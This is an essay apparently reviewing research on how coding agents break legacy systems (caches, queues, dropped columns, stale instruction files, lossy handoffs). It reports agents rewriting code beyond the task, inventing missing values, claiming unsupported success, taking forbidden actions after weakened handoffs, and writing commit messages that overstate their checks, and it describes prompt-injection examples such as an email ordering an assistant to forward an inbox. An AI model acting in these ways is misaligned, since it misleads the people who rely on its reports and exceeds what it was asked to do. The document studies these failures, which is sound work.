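Now suppose the company asks the agent to simplify the shop program instead. The database can answer only 2,000 requests a second, and the shop needs the cache to stay within that limit during the day. But the cache contains only copies of prices in the database, so it looks redundant from the code. Deleting it removes a few hundred lines and prevents stale prices, and every test still passes. If the release goes out at night, when the shop receives 1,500 requests a second, the problem appears only in the morning, when requests exceed the limit.

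Restoring the cache may not end the outage. The restored cache is empty and can fill only with answers from the database, which is too overloaded to answer in time. Customers reloading the page and programs retrying failed requests add to the load.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common framework for outages of this kind. In a metastable failure, some event overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the event has passed. The paper draws on years of experience with large systems. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues describe its examples as simplified versions of failures at Facebook. They also looked for the same pattern in the public incident reports of many other organisations.

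*Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (Soo, 2019) follows one such loop through the code of Honeycomb, a company that makes monitoring software. Honeycomb's servers cached the internal numbers of customers' datasets for 60 seconds. After an entry expired, every request for it went to the database until the first answer came back. This was normally quick, but one day the database stalled for about 1.5 seconds and requests piled up. They slowed the database further, so the cache took longer to refill and even more requests went to the database. A delayed clean-up step also deleted entries that the servers had just refilled. Eventually, the servers rejected most incoming traffic.

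The cache could have returned the expired value while a single request fetched a new one, if the developers had supplied a function to do this. The code had "nil" (no value) instead. Soo writes that supplying the function would have avoided the extra requests. A reader could see the "nil" in the code, but nothing beside it showed how much depended on it.

Current agents have trouble with such run-time effects even when they have all the code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 65 tasks built from seven applications, each consisting of several services that communicate over a network. The researchers deliberately slowed each application, and the agents had to make it fast again using the code of every service and a script that simulated users. The best of nine combinations of model and harness recovered an average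 of 42% of the lost speed. The most common failure was a change that worked correctly but did not measurably speed up the application. None of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose best models might do better. The experiment tested whether agents can find a bottleneck, which is related to recognising that a cache prevents one but is not the same task.

The shop's documentation needed to state that the database can answer 2,000 price requests a second and would receive 10,000 without the cache. An agent cannot get either number from the source code. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an engineer can build a model that predicts when a service is vulnerable to this kind of failure. A model of the shop would need the same two figures. The figures can also become outdated, for instance when the company buys a faster database or its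 traffic doubles.

### Messages that outlast the code that wrote them

Each order message in the queue contains a field called "qty", the number of items. The agent renames it "quantity" in the shop program, and the warehouse team makes the same change in its own program. Both teams release their versions at nine on the Monday after a sale, when 40,000 messages are waiting. The warehouse program processes 50 messages a second, so it needs

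$$\frac{40{,}000}{50} = 800$$

seconds, or 13 minutes and 20 seconds, to work through the messages in the old format. New orders join the back of the queue and do not change this figure.

The effect during those 13 minutes depends on how the warehouse program handles a missing field. If it assumes a quantity of one, a customer who ordered six plates receives one, and the program records the order as complete. The company discovers this silent failure when customers complain.

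If the program instead stops with an error, the queue usually delivers the message again. Retries help when the cause is temporary, such as a brief network fault, but a message in the wrong format fails every time. If the queue allows five attempts per message, the 40,000 old messages cause 200,000 attempts. At 50 attempts a second, the warehouse program spends about 67 minutes on them, which delays the new orders.

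After the last failed attempt, many queues move a message to a dead-letter queue, a separate store for messages that a program could not process. The orders can still be recovered if someone checks the store and sends them back in a format the program can read. Otherwise they stay there, although the shop has already confirmed them to the customers.

Retries can also hide a fault until it has grown. GitHub (2025) reported that connections between its search servers and the machines that distribute requests to them became unreliable on 12 August 2025. Retries masked the problem at first, but the queues of retried requests eventually overwhelmed the distributing machines, and at the worst point up to 75% of searches failed. Tang and colleagues describe a similar build-up between two data systems. Flink requested computing capacity from the resource manager YARN every half second. When YARN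 took longer to respond, Flink repeated all outstanding requests along with its new ones, until it had requested more than 4,000 units. Flink's code relied on a response within half a second, which YARN did not guarantee.

The shop's failure would not have happened if the documentation had said, "Up to 40,000 messages can wait in this queue after a sale, so the warehouse program must also accept the previous format." GitLab gives its developers similar advice about background jobs. An updated server may process a job that an old server created, and during an update, an old server may process a job that an updated one created. Some of GitLab's customers skip many monthly releases, so version 13.12 may process jobs from version 13.0. GitLab therefore avoids removing a job's arguments (the values passed to it) until a major release.

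Queues can also create dependencies unrelated to format. Many queues may deliver a message twice, for example if the warehouse program crashes after processing an order but before confirming that it has done so. The warehouse program therefore checks each order number against a list of completed orders. This check has no effect in tests that deliver every message once, so an agent tidying the code could easily remove it. Some customers would then receive two parcels. The comment "This queue can deliver an order twice" beside the check would explain its purpose.

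Programs can also depend on the order of messages. Suppose a single copy of the warehouse program processes all messages in sequence, so it always handles an order before its cancellation. To speed up processing, an agent changes the settings to run four copies in parallel. One copy may now handle a cancellation before another has recorded the order. It finds nothing to cancel and discards the message, and the goods are shipped anyway. The setting "copies = 1" looks like an oversight unless the documentation explains that cancellations must be processed after their orders.

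### A column that one job reads

The orders table has a "referrer" column that records which website sent the customer. The shop program fills it in but never reads it, and a search of the repository finds no other use. On 3 June, the agent removes the code that fills the column and drops the column. The shop continues to work normally, but on 30 June the commission job tries to read the column.

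The job may stop with an error, which is the better outcome. If it treats a missing value as "no referrer", it pays no commission and reports success. The company then learns of the mistake when a partner asks for the unpaid commission.

By then the data is gone, because the company keeps nightly backups for 14 days and the last one that includes the column expires on 17 June. Programmers can restore the deleted code from the repository's history at any time, but the history does not contain the table's data. Keeping backups longer would have saved the referrers of orders placed before the column was dropped, but not those of later orders, because the shop program stopped recording referrers on 3 June.

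The documentation should have included the sentence "On the last day of each month, the commission job reads orders.referrer." The less often a job runs, the longer a mistake can go unnoticed. If only an annual tax report had read orders.referrer, the mistake could have gone unnoticed for almost a year.

Even experienced engineers can misjudge whether a database column is in use. On 5 August 2025, GitHub dropped a column it described as "no longer in direct use" from a table that supports pull requests. An object-relational mapper, which translates between a program's objects and database tables, still included the column in some queries. Errors peaked at about 4% of web and API traffic. On 27 August, GitHub made the same kind of mistake with a table that supports its AI assistant Copilot, and an average of 36% of Copilot requests failed. GitHub had not yet finished the safeguards it planned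 after the first incident. After the second, it temporarily blocked all column drops.

GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) describes a similar loose reference from July 2026. Cancelling a data-copying operation deleted a table but left a reference to it, because the operation ran code that GitHub calls "misunderstood". The problem affected 113,930 attempts to create a pull request over 45 minutes. GitHub does not mention a coding agent in any of these three cases. It noticed each one within minutes because users send such requests constantly, whereas the shop's commission job runs once a month.

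GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* explains how a program can depend on a column that its code never mentions. Rails, GitLab's web framework, caches each table's list of columns when it starts. If someone drops a column while the program is running, Rails may still use the outdated list and cause errors. Database views, which are stored queries that programs can read like tables, may also refer to the column. GitLab therefore removes a column over three releases.

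A dropped column can cause errors even when no program queries it. Han and colleagues describe an old fault in Cassandra. A user creates a table, inserts two rows, drops the last column and requests the first row. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 each correctly return one row when used alone, but if the user upgrades from 2.2 to 3.0 and repeats the request, Cassandra can return both. The old version had left the dropped column's values on disk. When the new version skipped such a value at the end of a storage block, it failed to update its record of how far it had read, so it continued into the next row.

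### Jobs linked only by their start times

A scheduled job can depend on another even though neither refers to the other. In the invented shop, an export job starts at 1 a.m. and takes 40 minutes to write the day's 60,000 orders to a file. At 2 a.m. a purchasing job reads the file and orders new stock from suppliers. The purchasing job doesn't check that the export has finished, but the 20-minute gap has always been enough to keep the two jobs from overlapping.

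The agent adds an address check to the export, which takes 30 milliseconds per order. In a test with 100 orders, it adds three seconds. With 60,000 orders, it adds

$$60{,}000 \times 0.03 = 1{,}800$$

seconds, or 30 minutes, so the export now ends at 2:10 a.m. If it writes orders at a steady rate, the file lacks about 8,600 of them when the purchasing job reads it. The purchasing job orders too little stock and reports success, as does the export. A few days later some products sell out, and the obvious place to look for the fault is the purchasing job, which nobody has changed.

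The export's documentation should have included the sentence "The purchasing job reads this file at 2 a.m., whether or not the export has finished." Moving the purchasing job to 3 a.m. would fix the immediate problem, but the two jobs would overlap again once the number of orders grew by about 70%.

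## What agents do when the documentation contradicts the code

The kitchenware shop's documentation left out facts the agent needed. Documentation can also contradict the code. Supabase, which runs databases for other developers, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the web library React, but for another 13 days one of its files still stated that the dashboard used version 18 and instructed agents to skip version 19 patterns. Xu and Wu's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* gives this example and reports an experiment on whether agents follow the documentation or the code in such cases.

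### Forty projects with an outdated instruction file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. In every project, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file asked for another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with "print", which displays text, while all the modules used "logging", which lets an operator filter and store messages. Each feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds, including how to represent money.

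Models favor some conventions by default, so each kind of choice appeared in both directions. Some files contained instructions to use print where the code used logging, and others contained the reverse. The feature requests described only what the new code should do and did not mention conventions.

The two agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted each project twice under ordinary conditions and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. A script then compared the new code with the file and with the old code.

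Without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file, 4.2% matched the existing code, and the rest matched neither. The share that matched the file was higher for Codex CLI (93.9%) than for Claude Code (86.4%). Claude Code followed the file less than half the time for money and configuration, the only exceptions among the 16 kinds.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final replies in 79 of 80 runs, so it had not simply overlooked the code, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. One reply listed four modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. A user who reads such a reply learns about the conflict, but only after the new code is written. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies.

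In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of these runs. In one project the file specified string constants, so the agent replaced a type named Column with strings, and the tests could no longer import Column. The rewritten project may have been internally consistent, but the tests relied on the old code, as other programs might. In a legacy system, such programs are often in other repositories, where the agent cannot see or update them.

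### A proposed cause

Xu and Wu trace this behaviour to the way instruction files are written, delivered and ranked.

Many lines in these files are written as commands but describe the code. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" describes how the modules reported progress when someone wrote the line. Once the team switches to logging, that description is false, but the line still reads as an instruction to use print().

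The harness then delivers the line as an instruction. Claude Code puts the project's CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt (the agent maker's standing text), with an introduction stating that these instructions override the model's default behaviour. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message and marks it as instructions, but without the emphatic introduction. The code arrives as tool output, and only after the agent has opened the module that contains it.

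Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text that the model will read. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that opens a message ordering it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The paper proposes ranking the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above tool output. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between the system and the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the general principle that every instruction has an authority level, which settles conflicts.

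Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking formally. Start with the set of all possible responses and go through the roles from the highest to the lowest. Let $A_i$ be the responses that the instructions of role *i* allow, and $S_{i-1}$ the responses still acceptable after the higher roles. The responses that remain acceptable after role *i* are

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap A_i$$

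unless no response belongs to both sets. In that case the model should ignore the conflicting instructions of role *i*, and $S_i$ is the same as $S_{i-1}$.

A lower role can narrow the choice but never overrule a higher one. Training on conflicts between roles raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

According to Xu and Wu, the same training gives an outdated line in an instruction file priority over the code it once described.

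### How well the evidence supports this explanation

The formal rule doesn't quite cover this case. A module that uses logging contains no instruction to use logging, so it rules out no response. The outdated line in the documentation allows only print, and nothing of lower rank conflicts with it. By this definition, the outdated line therefore prevails without any comparison between its rank and the code's.

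The training data also dealt with hidden commands, not facts. In another example from Wallace and colleagues, a web search returns a basketball score along with an order to email the user's conversation to an attacker. The model should ignore the order but still report the score. Their training data on injected text in tool output covered only web browsing. Models may have generalised from "ignore commands in tool output" to "give less weight to anything in tool output", but neither paper tests this.

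The agents may simply have followed an instruction that they had not been told was out of date. This simpler explanation fits the main results equally well. Xu and Wu correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence giving the code precedence would reverse the result, but both outcomes would also be expected if the agents were just obeying instructions.

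The experiment shows that a statement about precedence can change the outcome even when the outdated file's wording and position stay the same. It also suggests that agents don't need an emphatic introduction like Claude Code's to follow the file, since Codex CLI has none and followed it even more often. The researchers didn't test the role of tool output, which would have required delivering the same outdated text in different ways, for example as an instruction in some runs and as the contents of an opened file in others. They also didn't test the effect of rewording the text from "Use print()" to "The modules use print()".

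*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed contradictory rules in different parts of an agent's input. Agents followed rules in project files as often as those in system prompts and user instructions, and more often than those in tool or skill descriptions. This is partial evidence that instruction files strongly influence agents. However, the result for tool descriptions may not apply to tool output, and the test used only four artificial conflicts and nine older models.

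Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents also deferred to written rules when the rules were in an ordinary project file called STYLE.md. The tasks told agents to reread this file, so its text presumably reached the model as tool output, just as the code did. The agents still followed the written rules over the code in all 39 trials. A document therefore probably doesn't have to arrive as an instruction to override the code, although telling agents to reread the file may have given it authority. The researchers leave open whether the cause is authority, the difference between prose and code, or the order in which the agent read the two.

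### The sentence that gives code precedence

In their experiment, Xu and Wu used one extra sentence to tell agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in their final reply. They put the sentence in the instruction file that applies to all of a user's projects, so nobody had to find the outdated line first.

With the sentence added, the agents followed the code in 658 of 720 choices (91.4%), compared with 4.2% before. Claude Code's share rose from 7.5% to 94.4%, and Codex CLI's from 0.8% to 88.3%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and both reported conflicts in every final reply. All tests passed in all 160 runs, and the runs took slightly less time than before.

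This is a large effect for one sentence, but some new code still departed from the old. If each choice followed the code with a probability of 0.914, independently of the others, the chance of at least one departure in a feature with four choices would be

$$1 - 0.914^4 \approx 0.30$$

or about 30%. Departures probably cluster in certain projects or kinds of choice, which would make the true share of affected features lower.

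The sentence also can't help unless the agent can see a contradiction. It would not protect the field "old_rate" in the imaginary payroll system, because the generated summary and the visible code agree there and both mislead the agent.

### When the code is the outdated party

In all 40 projects the instruction file was out of date and the code was right, so following the code always counted as success. In a half-finished migration, following the code can be the wrong choice. For example, Ghimire and Damian found 74 remaining uses of a library in a project whose instruction file forbids it. An agent that followed the extra sentence there would add another use. Nobody has tested the sentence in such a project.

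*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from 5,625 trials of how agents choose between existing code and a stated intention. In most trials, the agents had to add another function for tasks to a small web application with three files that handle tasks and three that handle projects. They could write the function in either of two ways, for example with a task's identifier as a number or as text, and the tests accepted both. The researchers studied six such pairs of options with four combinations of model and harness.

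When the application contained no examples, all four agents had the same strong preferences. In 359 of 360 runs, the agent chose the option that it chose in most of its runs. But when all six existing files used the opposite option and no document contradicted them, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 runs.

The researchers also mixed the two options in the existing code, as happens partway through a migration. The task told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, much as the sentence from Xu and Wu does. Suppose the team is moving to the option the researchers call the alternative. With one of the three task files converted, 21% of the new functions used the alternative. With two converted, the share was 49%, so about half of the new code still used the old form. With all three converted, it was 96%.

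Results varied widely around this average. With two files converted, agents wrote identifiers in the new form in 49 of 60 runs, but followed the new way of naming yes-or-no fields in only 1 of 60. Which files were converted could matter more than how many. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose how to write field names, it used the new form in 11 of 15 runs if only the file that lists tasks was converted, and in none if the other two task files were converted instead. Zhu and colleagues did not find out why the file that lists tasks had so much influence.

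Teams often migrate a system one part at a time. When all three project files used the alternative but the task files did not, only 13 of 360 new task functions (4%) adopted it. The agents seem to have seen the project files. In one set of 45 trials, those files were always in view, and the agents discussed the difference in 22 session records. A team that has finished migrating its project files should therefore not expect agents to carry the alternative over to tasks.

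A written rule led agents to depart from the existing code. Zhu and colleagues set all six files to one option and asked two agents to use the other, on two of the pairs. With no guidance, none of 60 runs used the requested option. With a rule that named this option and gave it precedence over the existing code, 59 of 60 runs used it and passed the tests. With a short code example in the task description and no rule, 38 of 60 runs succeeded. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 8 of 15 runs on one pair and in none on the other.

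The comparison also bears on the cause that Xu and Wu propose, because explicit wording evidently matters as well as the channel. The rule and the example were both in the task description, so they had the same rank, but the rule was far more effective for Sonnet. The experiment doesn't show whether the command itself or the statement of precedence made the difference, because the rule contained both.

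The rule worked equally well in an instruction file, with 60 successes in 60 runs. In four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript, a rule in the instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120. That rule covered only whether to wrap a response in an outer "data" field.

An agent that follows documented rules over existing code helps a team in the middle of a migration, when the rules are newer than the code, but makes mistakes when the rules are out of date. The text of a rule rarely shows whether the rule or the code changed more recently, so a general instruction to trust either the documentation or the code will fail in some projects.

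A user could keep the general sentence and add a specific rule for the migration, stating that the rule takes precedence over existing code. The agent would then have two conflicting instructions, and Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that the model may choose arbitrarily when instructions contradict each other. Neither experiment tested the two together, so it isn't known which one the agent would follow.

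When a system is being moved to another language, "existing code" can mean either the old code or the new. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a migration from Visual Basic 6, a Microsoft language from the 1990s, to C#. The agent could read the old source but not edit it. One instruction file described the old code, and another gave the conventions for the new system, which at first consisted only of a template. The old code is the reference for what the program must do, while the second file governs how to write the new version. An agent told to prefer the conventions of existing code could carry Visual Basic conventions into C#.

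The same distinction matters for business rules. Suppose a payroll specification correctly gives this year's tax allowance, but the program still uses last year's. The sentence mentions only "conventions", but an agent might apply it to the allowance too and leave the error in place. Xu and Wu tested only coding conventions, so their experiment doesn't show whether an agent would do this.

### Is outdated guidance worse than none?

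If agents follow outdated rules so readily, deleting an old instruction file may be better than leaving it in place. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that it is, and they have the most direct evidence for it.

Their STYLE.md contained ten rules for things such as money amounts, timestamps and function names. In their first experiment, the existing code contradicted either four or all ten of the rules. A script issued the tasks one at a time, and each task needed different arithmetic, so that an agent couldn't solve them all with one template. The agents followed the document in every decision where it conflicted with the code.

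Some of those rules described good practice, so a sensible programmer might have followed them anyway. In other trials, the researchers therefore put the worse practice in the document and the better one in the code. Agents still followed the document. They calculated money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code counted whole cents. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code had often not followed the file on money, so this result may depend on the model or how the task is set.

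A further experiment compared three situations, with ten trials of twelve tasks in each, and the researchers scored 3,385 decisions in total. When the standard agreed with the code, agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions. When there was no standard but the code showed the better form, they chose it in 33%. When the standard required the worse form, they never chose the better one.

The outdated standard was clearly worse here than no standard, because it removed the influence the code would otherwise have had on the agents' decisions. With no standard, two thirds of decisions still took the worse form. Deleting an outdated rule would have brought only a third of the improvement that correcting it would have.

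The 33% figure is surprisingly low compared with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents almost always followed existing code when it was entirely consistent. Part of the difference may be that those agents were told to follow the code's conventions. The agents also faced different choices in the two studies, and agents copy some kinds of convention more readily than others. The harm from having no rule therefore probably varies widely between projects.

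The claim is weaker for other kinds of guidance. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed as many tool calls when the instruction file had no test command as when it had an outdated one. An outdated convention usually produces code that runs, whereas an outdated path or command can fail at once.

Comments in code also have mixed effects. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) gave weaker models comments from a stronger source while the models wrote code. Correct comments raised the success rate by 17.2% on average. Comments that described a wrong solution left it unchanged, and comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. These comments are hints about a single piece of code and don't have the authority of a project's rules, but the results show that wrong guidance does not always do harm.

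None of these experiments tested false statements about caches, queues or scheduled jobs. Such a statement could do more harm than no statement if it stopped an agent from asking someone who knows the system. It could also make no difference, because even without the summary that calls "old_rate" unused, an agent might well delete the field after searching for uses of it and finding none.

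## How a missing fact becomes a plan and then a code change

An agent might delete the payroll column "old_rate" after finding no use of it in the repository. The agent read the code correctly but was missing the fact that a month-end job on another server reads the column. Mohammadi and colleagues proposed a way to count such missing facts and withheld facts from agents to see what the agents would do.

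### Counting the missing facts

They call the count coherence debt. For an edit *e*, let *C* be the set of facts that the edit requires, *R* the facts in the agent's recent context and *K* the facts that the model knows from training. The debt is the number of required facts that neither source supplies:

$$D(e) = |C \setminus (R \cup K)|$$

Suppose that dropping old_rate safely requires three facts. Changes to the salary table must go through a migration script, which alters the database at release ($f_1$). The month-end job reads old_rate ($f_2$). The staff portal keeps a cached copy of the table and expects the column to be there ($f_3$). The company has documented only the migration script, and no model knows the company's private systems from training, so

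$$D = |\{f_1, f_2, f_3\} \setminus (\{f_1\} \cup \varnothing)| = 2$$

Coherence debt counts absent facts, so it is 2 whether the agent has the generated summary, which falsely calls old_rate unused, or no summary at all. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also cannot represent two available facts that contradict each other. Even a debt of zero doesn't guarantee a correct edit.

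The debt also depends on the check that decides whether a task has succeeded, because the researchers define the required facts relative to that check. If the check is the repository's test suite, which never runs the month-end job or the portal, then $f_2$ and $f_3$ are not required and the debt is zero. The debt is 2 only if success includes paying people correctly on the 28th.

Nobody can calculate the coherence debt of a real legacy system in advance, because that requires a list of the missing facts. Mohammadi and colleagues tried to estimate it from session records by checking whether an agent had recently opened the files connected by imports to the one it was editing. In 122 usable records of work on real GitHub issues, the estimate separated successes from failures no better than chance. This may be because the models already knew those popular projects from training, or because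 imports are a poor guide to what an edit requires. For now, coherence debt helps explain failures after they happen but doesn't predict them.

### What agents do without the facts

The main experiment used four invented programming libraries, each with an old version, a new version and twelve requirements for moving code from one to the other. In 154 trials, models received a description of the task but no files, tools or migration rules, and they met none of the requirements. In 300 matched trials, the prompt also contained the list of changes and the source files. Of these trials, 299 met at least nine requirements and 213 met all twelve.

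The first result is unsurprising, since no model can predict the names in a library it has never seen, and the researchers treat it mainly as calibration. A fifth invented library better shows how far general knowledge helps. Its design resembled features of the languages Rust and Elm, and most models met three of the twelve requirements by analogy but missed a name change specific to that library. Similarly, a model trained on many payroll systems would probably get the usual parts of an unfamiliar one right but miss the company's exceptions.

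Different models also tend to have the same gaps. Researchers asked models to migrate code that uses Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, without access to the files. In 32 of 36 trials, the migrated code passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When they renamed the library's functions so that memory was little help, 66 of 70 trials across seven model families passed the same 24 tests. Asking a second model to check the first may therefore add little if both lack the same fact.

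Another experiment more closely resembles a hidden dependency. Agents with tools had to make three files agree on a value that appeared in only one of them. They had to write the value out rather than import it, so nothing in the code connected the files. Each task had eight such values, and each value supported four tests. With two, four, six or all eight values withheld, the median run passed 24, 16, 8 and 0 of the 32 tests, respectively, so it failed only the tests that depended on the missing values. When half the values were missing, all five combinations of model and harness lost about half the work, even though some processed many times more text than others.

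This neat relationship comes from the design, which used eight unrelated values. But facts about a legacy system overlap. If the agent had known about either the month-end job or the staff portal, it would probably have left old_rate alone, so documenting either one might have prevented both failures.

The agents responded to a missing value in several ways. Some searched elsewhere in the repository, which does no harm. Others left placeholders or guessed, and in one run the agent created all eight missing files and filled them with invented values. Others reported that they were blocked. When the researchers withheld every value, agents did this in 17 of 46 runs: Claude Opus in all eight of its runs, Claude Fable in six of eight, Claude Sonnet in two of eight and Claude Haiku in one of eight. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did so in eight runs, and GLM-5.2 in the harness opencode never did so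 in six. The samples are small, but the four Claude models ran in the same harness, so the differences among them probably come from the models.

Other researchers have also found that agents continue when they should stop or ask. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues added twelve kinds of obstacle to repair tasks that agents could otherwise have solved. Evidence that the agents could not progress without outside help usually appeared within a few steps, but they rarely acted on it. They persisted, tried unwanted workarounds or claimed a success that the record did not support. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask about unclear instructions, reports that the most common failure with a single prompt is to build on a likely assumption without asking. For example, an agent told to "clean up" data may delete every row with a missing value. Some requests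 leave no safe assumption, such as one in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) that refers to an "overall" rating without specifying which of the database's seven similarly labeled rating columns it means.

In all of these tests, the agent could in principle notice that something was missing, such as a deleted file or an undefined term. But nothing in the payroll repository indicates that a month-end job exists, so even a model that always reports missing files may drop old_rate.

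### One sentence from summary to commit

There may be several documents between the search that justified a change and the code the agent writes. The invented example below traces one finding about old_rate.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Search result | On 3 June, no file in the payroll repository referred to old_rate. |
| Summary | This column is no longer used. |
| Plan | Simplify the salary table by removing unused columns such as old_rate. |
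| Task list | 4. Drop old_rate. 5. Remove it from the test data. |
| Code | ALTER TABLE salary DROP COLUMN old_rate; |
| Commit message | Remove unused column old_rate |

The search result is true, but the summary leaves out the result's source and scope, so a reader can't tell that nobody searched the other servers. The words "no longer" also imply that a program once used the column, which nobody checked.

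More information can be lost when a tool builds an overview from summaries instead of the original material, as CodeWiki does for larger modules. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this kind of loss in 56 small invented game worlds with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, so each note drew on the previous note and one new round. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost in the chain of notes.

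The length of the notes accounted for only part of the loss. When each writer could also read the complete record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Telling writers to record their evidence made little difference. The percentages don't carry over to code, because the players had to work out rules over several rounds, whereas a search for old_rate gives its result at once. But the comparison suggests that a tool should write its overview from the code or the original search results where it can, rather than from its own earlier summaries.

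The plan loses the uncertainty. In the summary, "This column is no longer used" is a statement that someone could question, but in the plan it becomes the adjective "unused" in a sentence about simplifying the table. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. A model can pass on the same instruction whether it chose between two interpretations by a narrow margin or with near certainty. The next agent receives the decision without the doubt and tends to trust it too much. In the paper's experiments, this overconfidence fell in every model tested when the next model also received a signal of the uncertainty.

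Planning may also weaken or remove a written warning. Suppose the summary had read, "Appears unused. Do not drop before the operations team confirms." Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to conditions like this one in invented office requests, such as sending a document that still needs security approval. One model call correctly identified the unmet condition, another wrote a handoff such as a plan or summary, and a third chose an action from that text alone. When the handoff worked the condition into an existing plan, it weakened or dropped the condition in 65.3% of cases, and the last model chose a forbidden action in 29.2%. After several rounds of shortening, the figures were 97.2% and 31.9%. When the researchers passed on the original condition unchanged, it remained binding every time and the last model never chose a forbidden action.

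Often the text still mentioned the condition but treated it as a formality. In a further test, models given the weakened text chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Restoring only the unmet requirement reduced this to 73.4%, while restoring only the explicit stop reduced it to zero. "Do not drop" may therefore protect the payroll column better than "operations has not confirmed". The last model was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, and the action rates depend partly on those instructions. In another test, a prompt to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6% with the same weakened text.

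The task list no longer includes any reason for the change. If the harness gives task 4 to a separate agent, that agent receives an instruction to drop a column but not the reason, so it can't check whether the reason is true. It also lacks anything else that only the planning agent knew. Mohammadi and colleagues use the term "handoff gap" for cases where one agent has a current fact that never reaches the agent doing the work.

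*AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied such gaps in real code by dividing 19 tasks from 16 repositories among agents and checking 52 dependencies between the parts, such as a function that one agent had to supply for another. In one arrangement, the agents worked at the same time without seeing each other's unfinished changes, and a managing agent could give feedback but not edit the code. Across ten openly available models, the results passed 48.0% of the tests on average but satisfied only 18.8% of the dependencies. Of the 190 results, 32 passed at least 80% of the tests but satisfied fewer than half of the dependencies, and 26 of those 32 satisfied none. These agents lacked information about each other's current work rather than about an old server, but in both cases a part can look finished while its connection to another part is broken.

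The line of code that drops old_rate doesn't show what the agent had checked. An engineer who had spent a week confirming that nothing reads the column would have written the same line. The change also removes old_rate from the test data, so later searches of the current files will find even fewer traces of it.

Finally, the commit message puts the claim into the repository's permanent history. "Remove unused column old_rate" reads like the outcome of an investigation, and a programmer who finds it two years later has little reason to doubt it. Longer reports by agents have similar gaps. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record recovered 92.7% of the answers, while those with only the agents' reports recovered 52.0%. The largest group of unrecovered facts were those the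 reports mentioned in too little detail. The commit message likewise gives the judgement "unused" but leaves out the search behind it.

### How early errors reach the final result

No experiment has followed a false sentence about a legacy system through all of these stages, but several have measured how errors persist or spread in other kinds of work.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to everyday programming. It covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. The median failed run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the run was typically beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter the repository's folder failed without a message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong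 place. It received the first error message 21 steps later.

Unverified assumptions were the largest single cause, at 30.7% of the failed runs. The researchers place them in a broader group, 57.9% of the total, in which the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The old_rate case is different because the agent had no access to the information it needed. The models also date from 2025, and current ones would outperform them. The timing is still relevant to legacy systems, where the first visible sign of a problem may not appear until a month-end job runs.

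Agents often keep an early mistaken assumption even when they meet evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, mostly on questions that required searching the web. In the runs where the timing could be measured, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. When agents ran into trouble, they usually made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, and no response completely removed the error.

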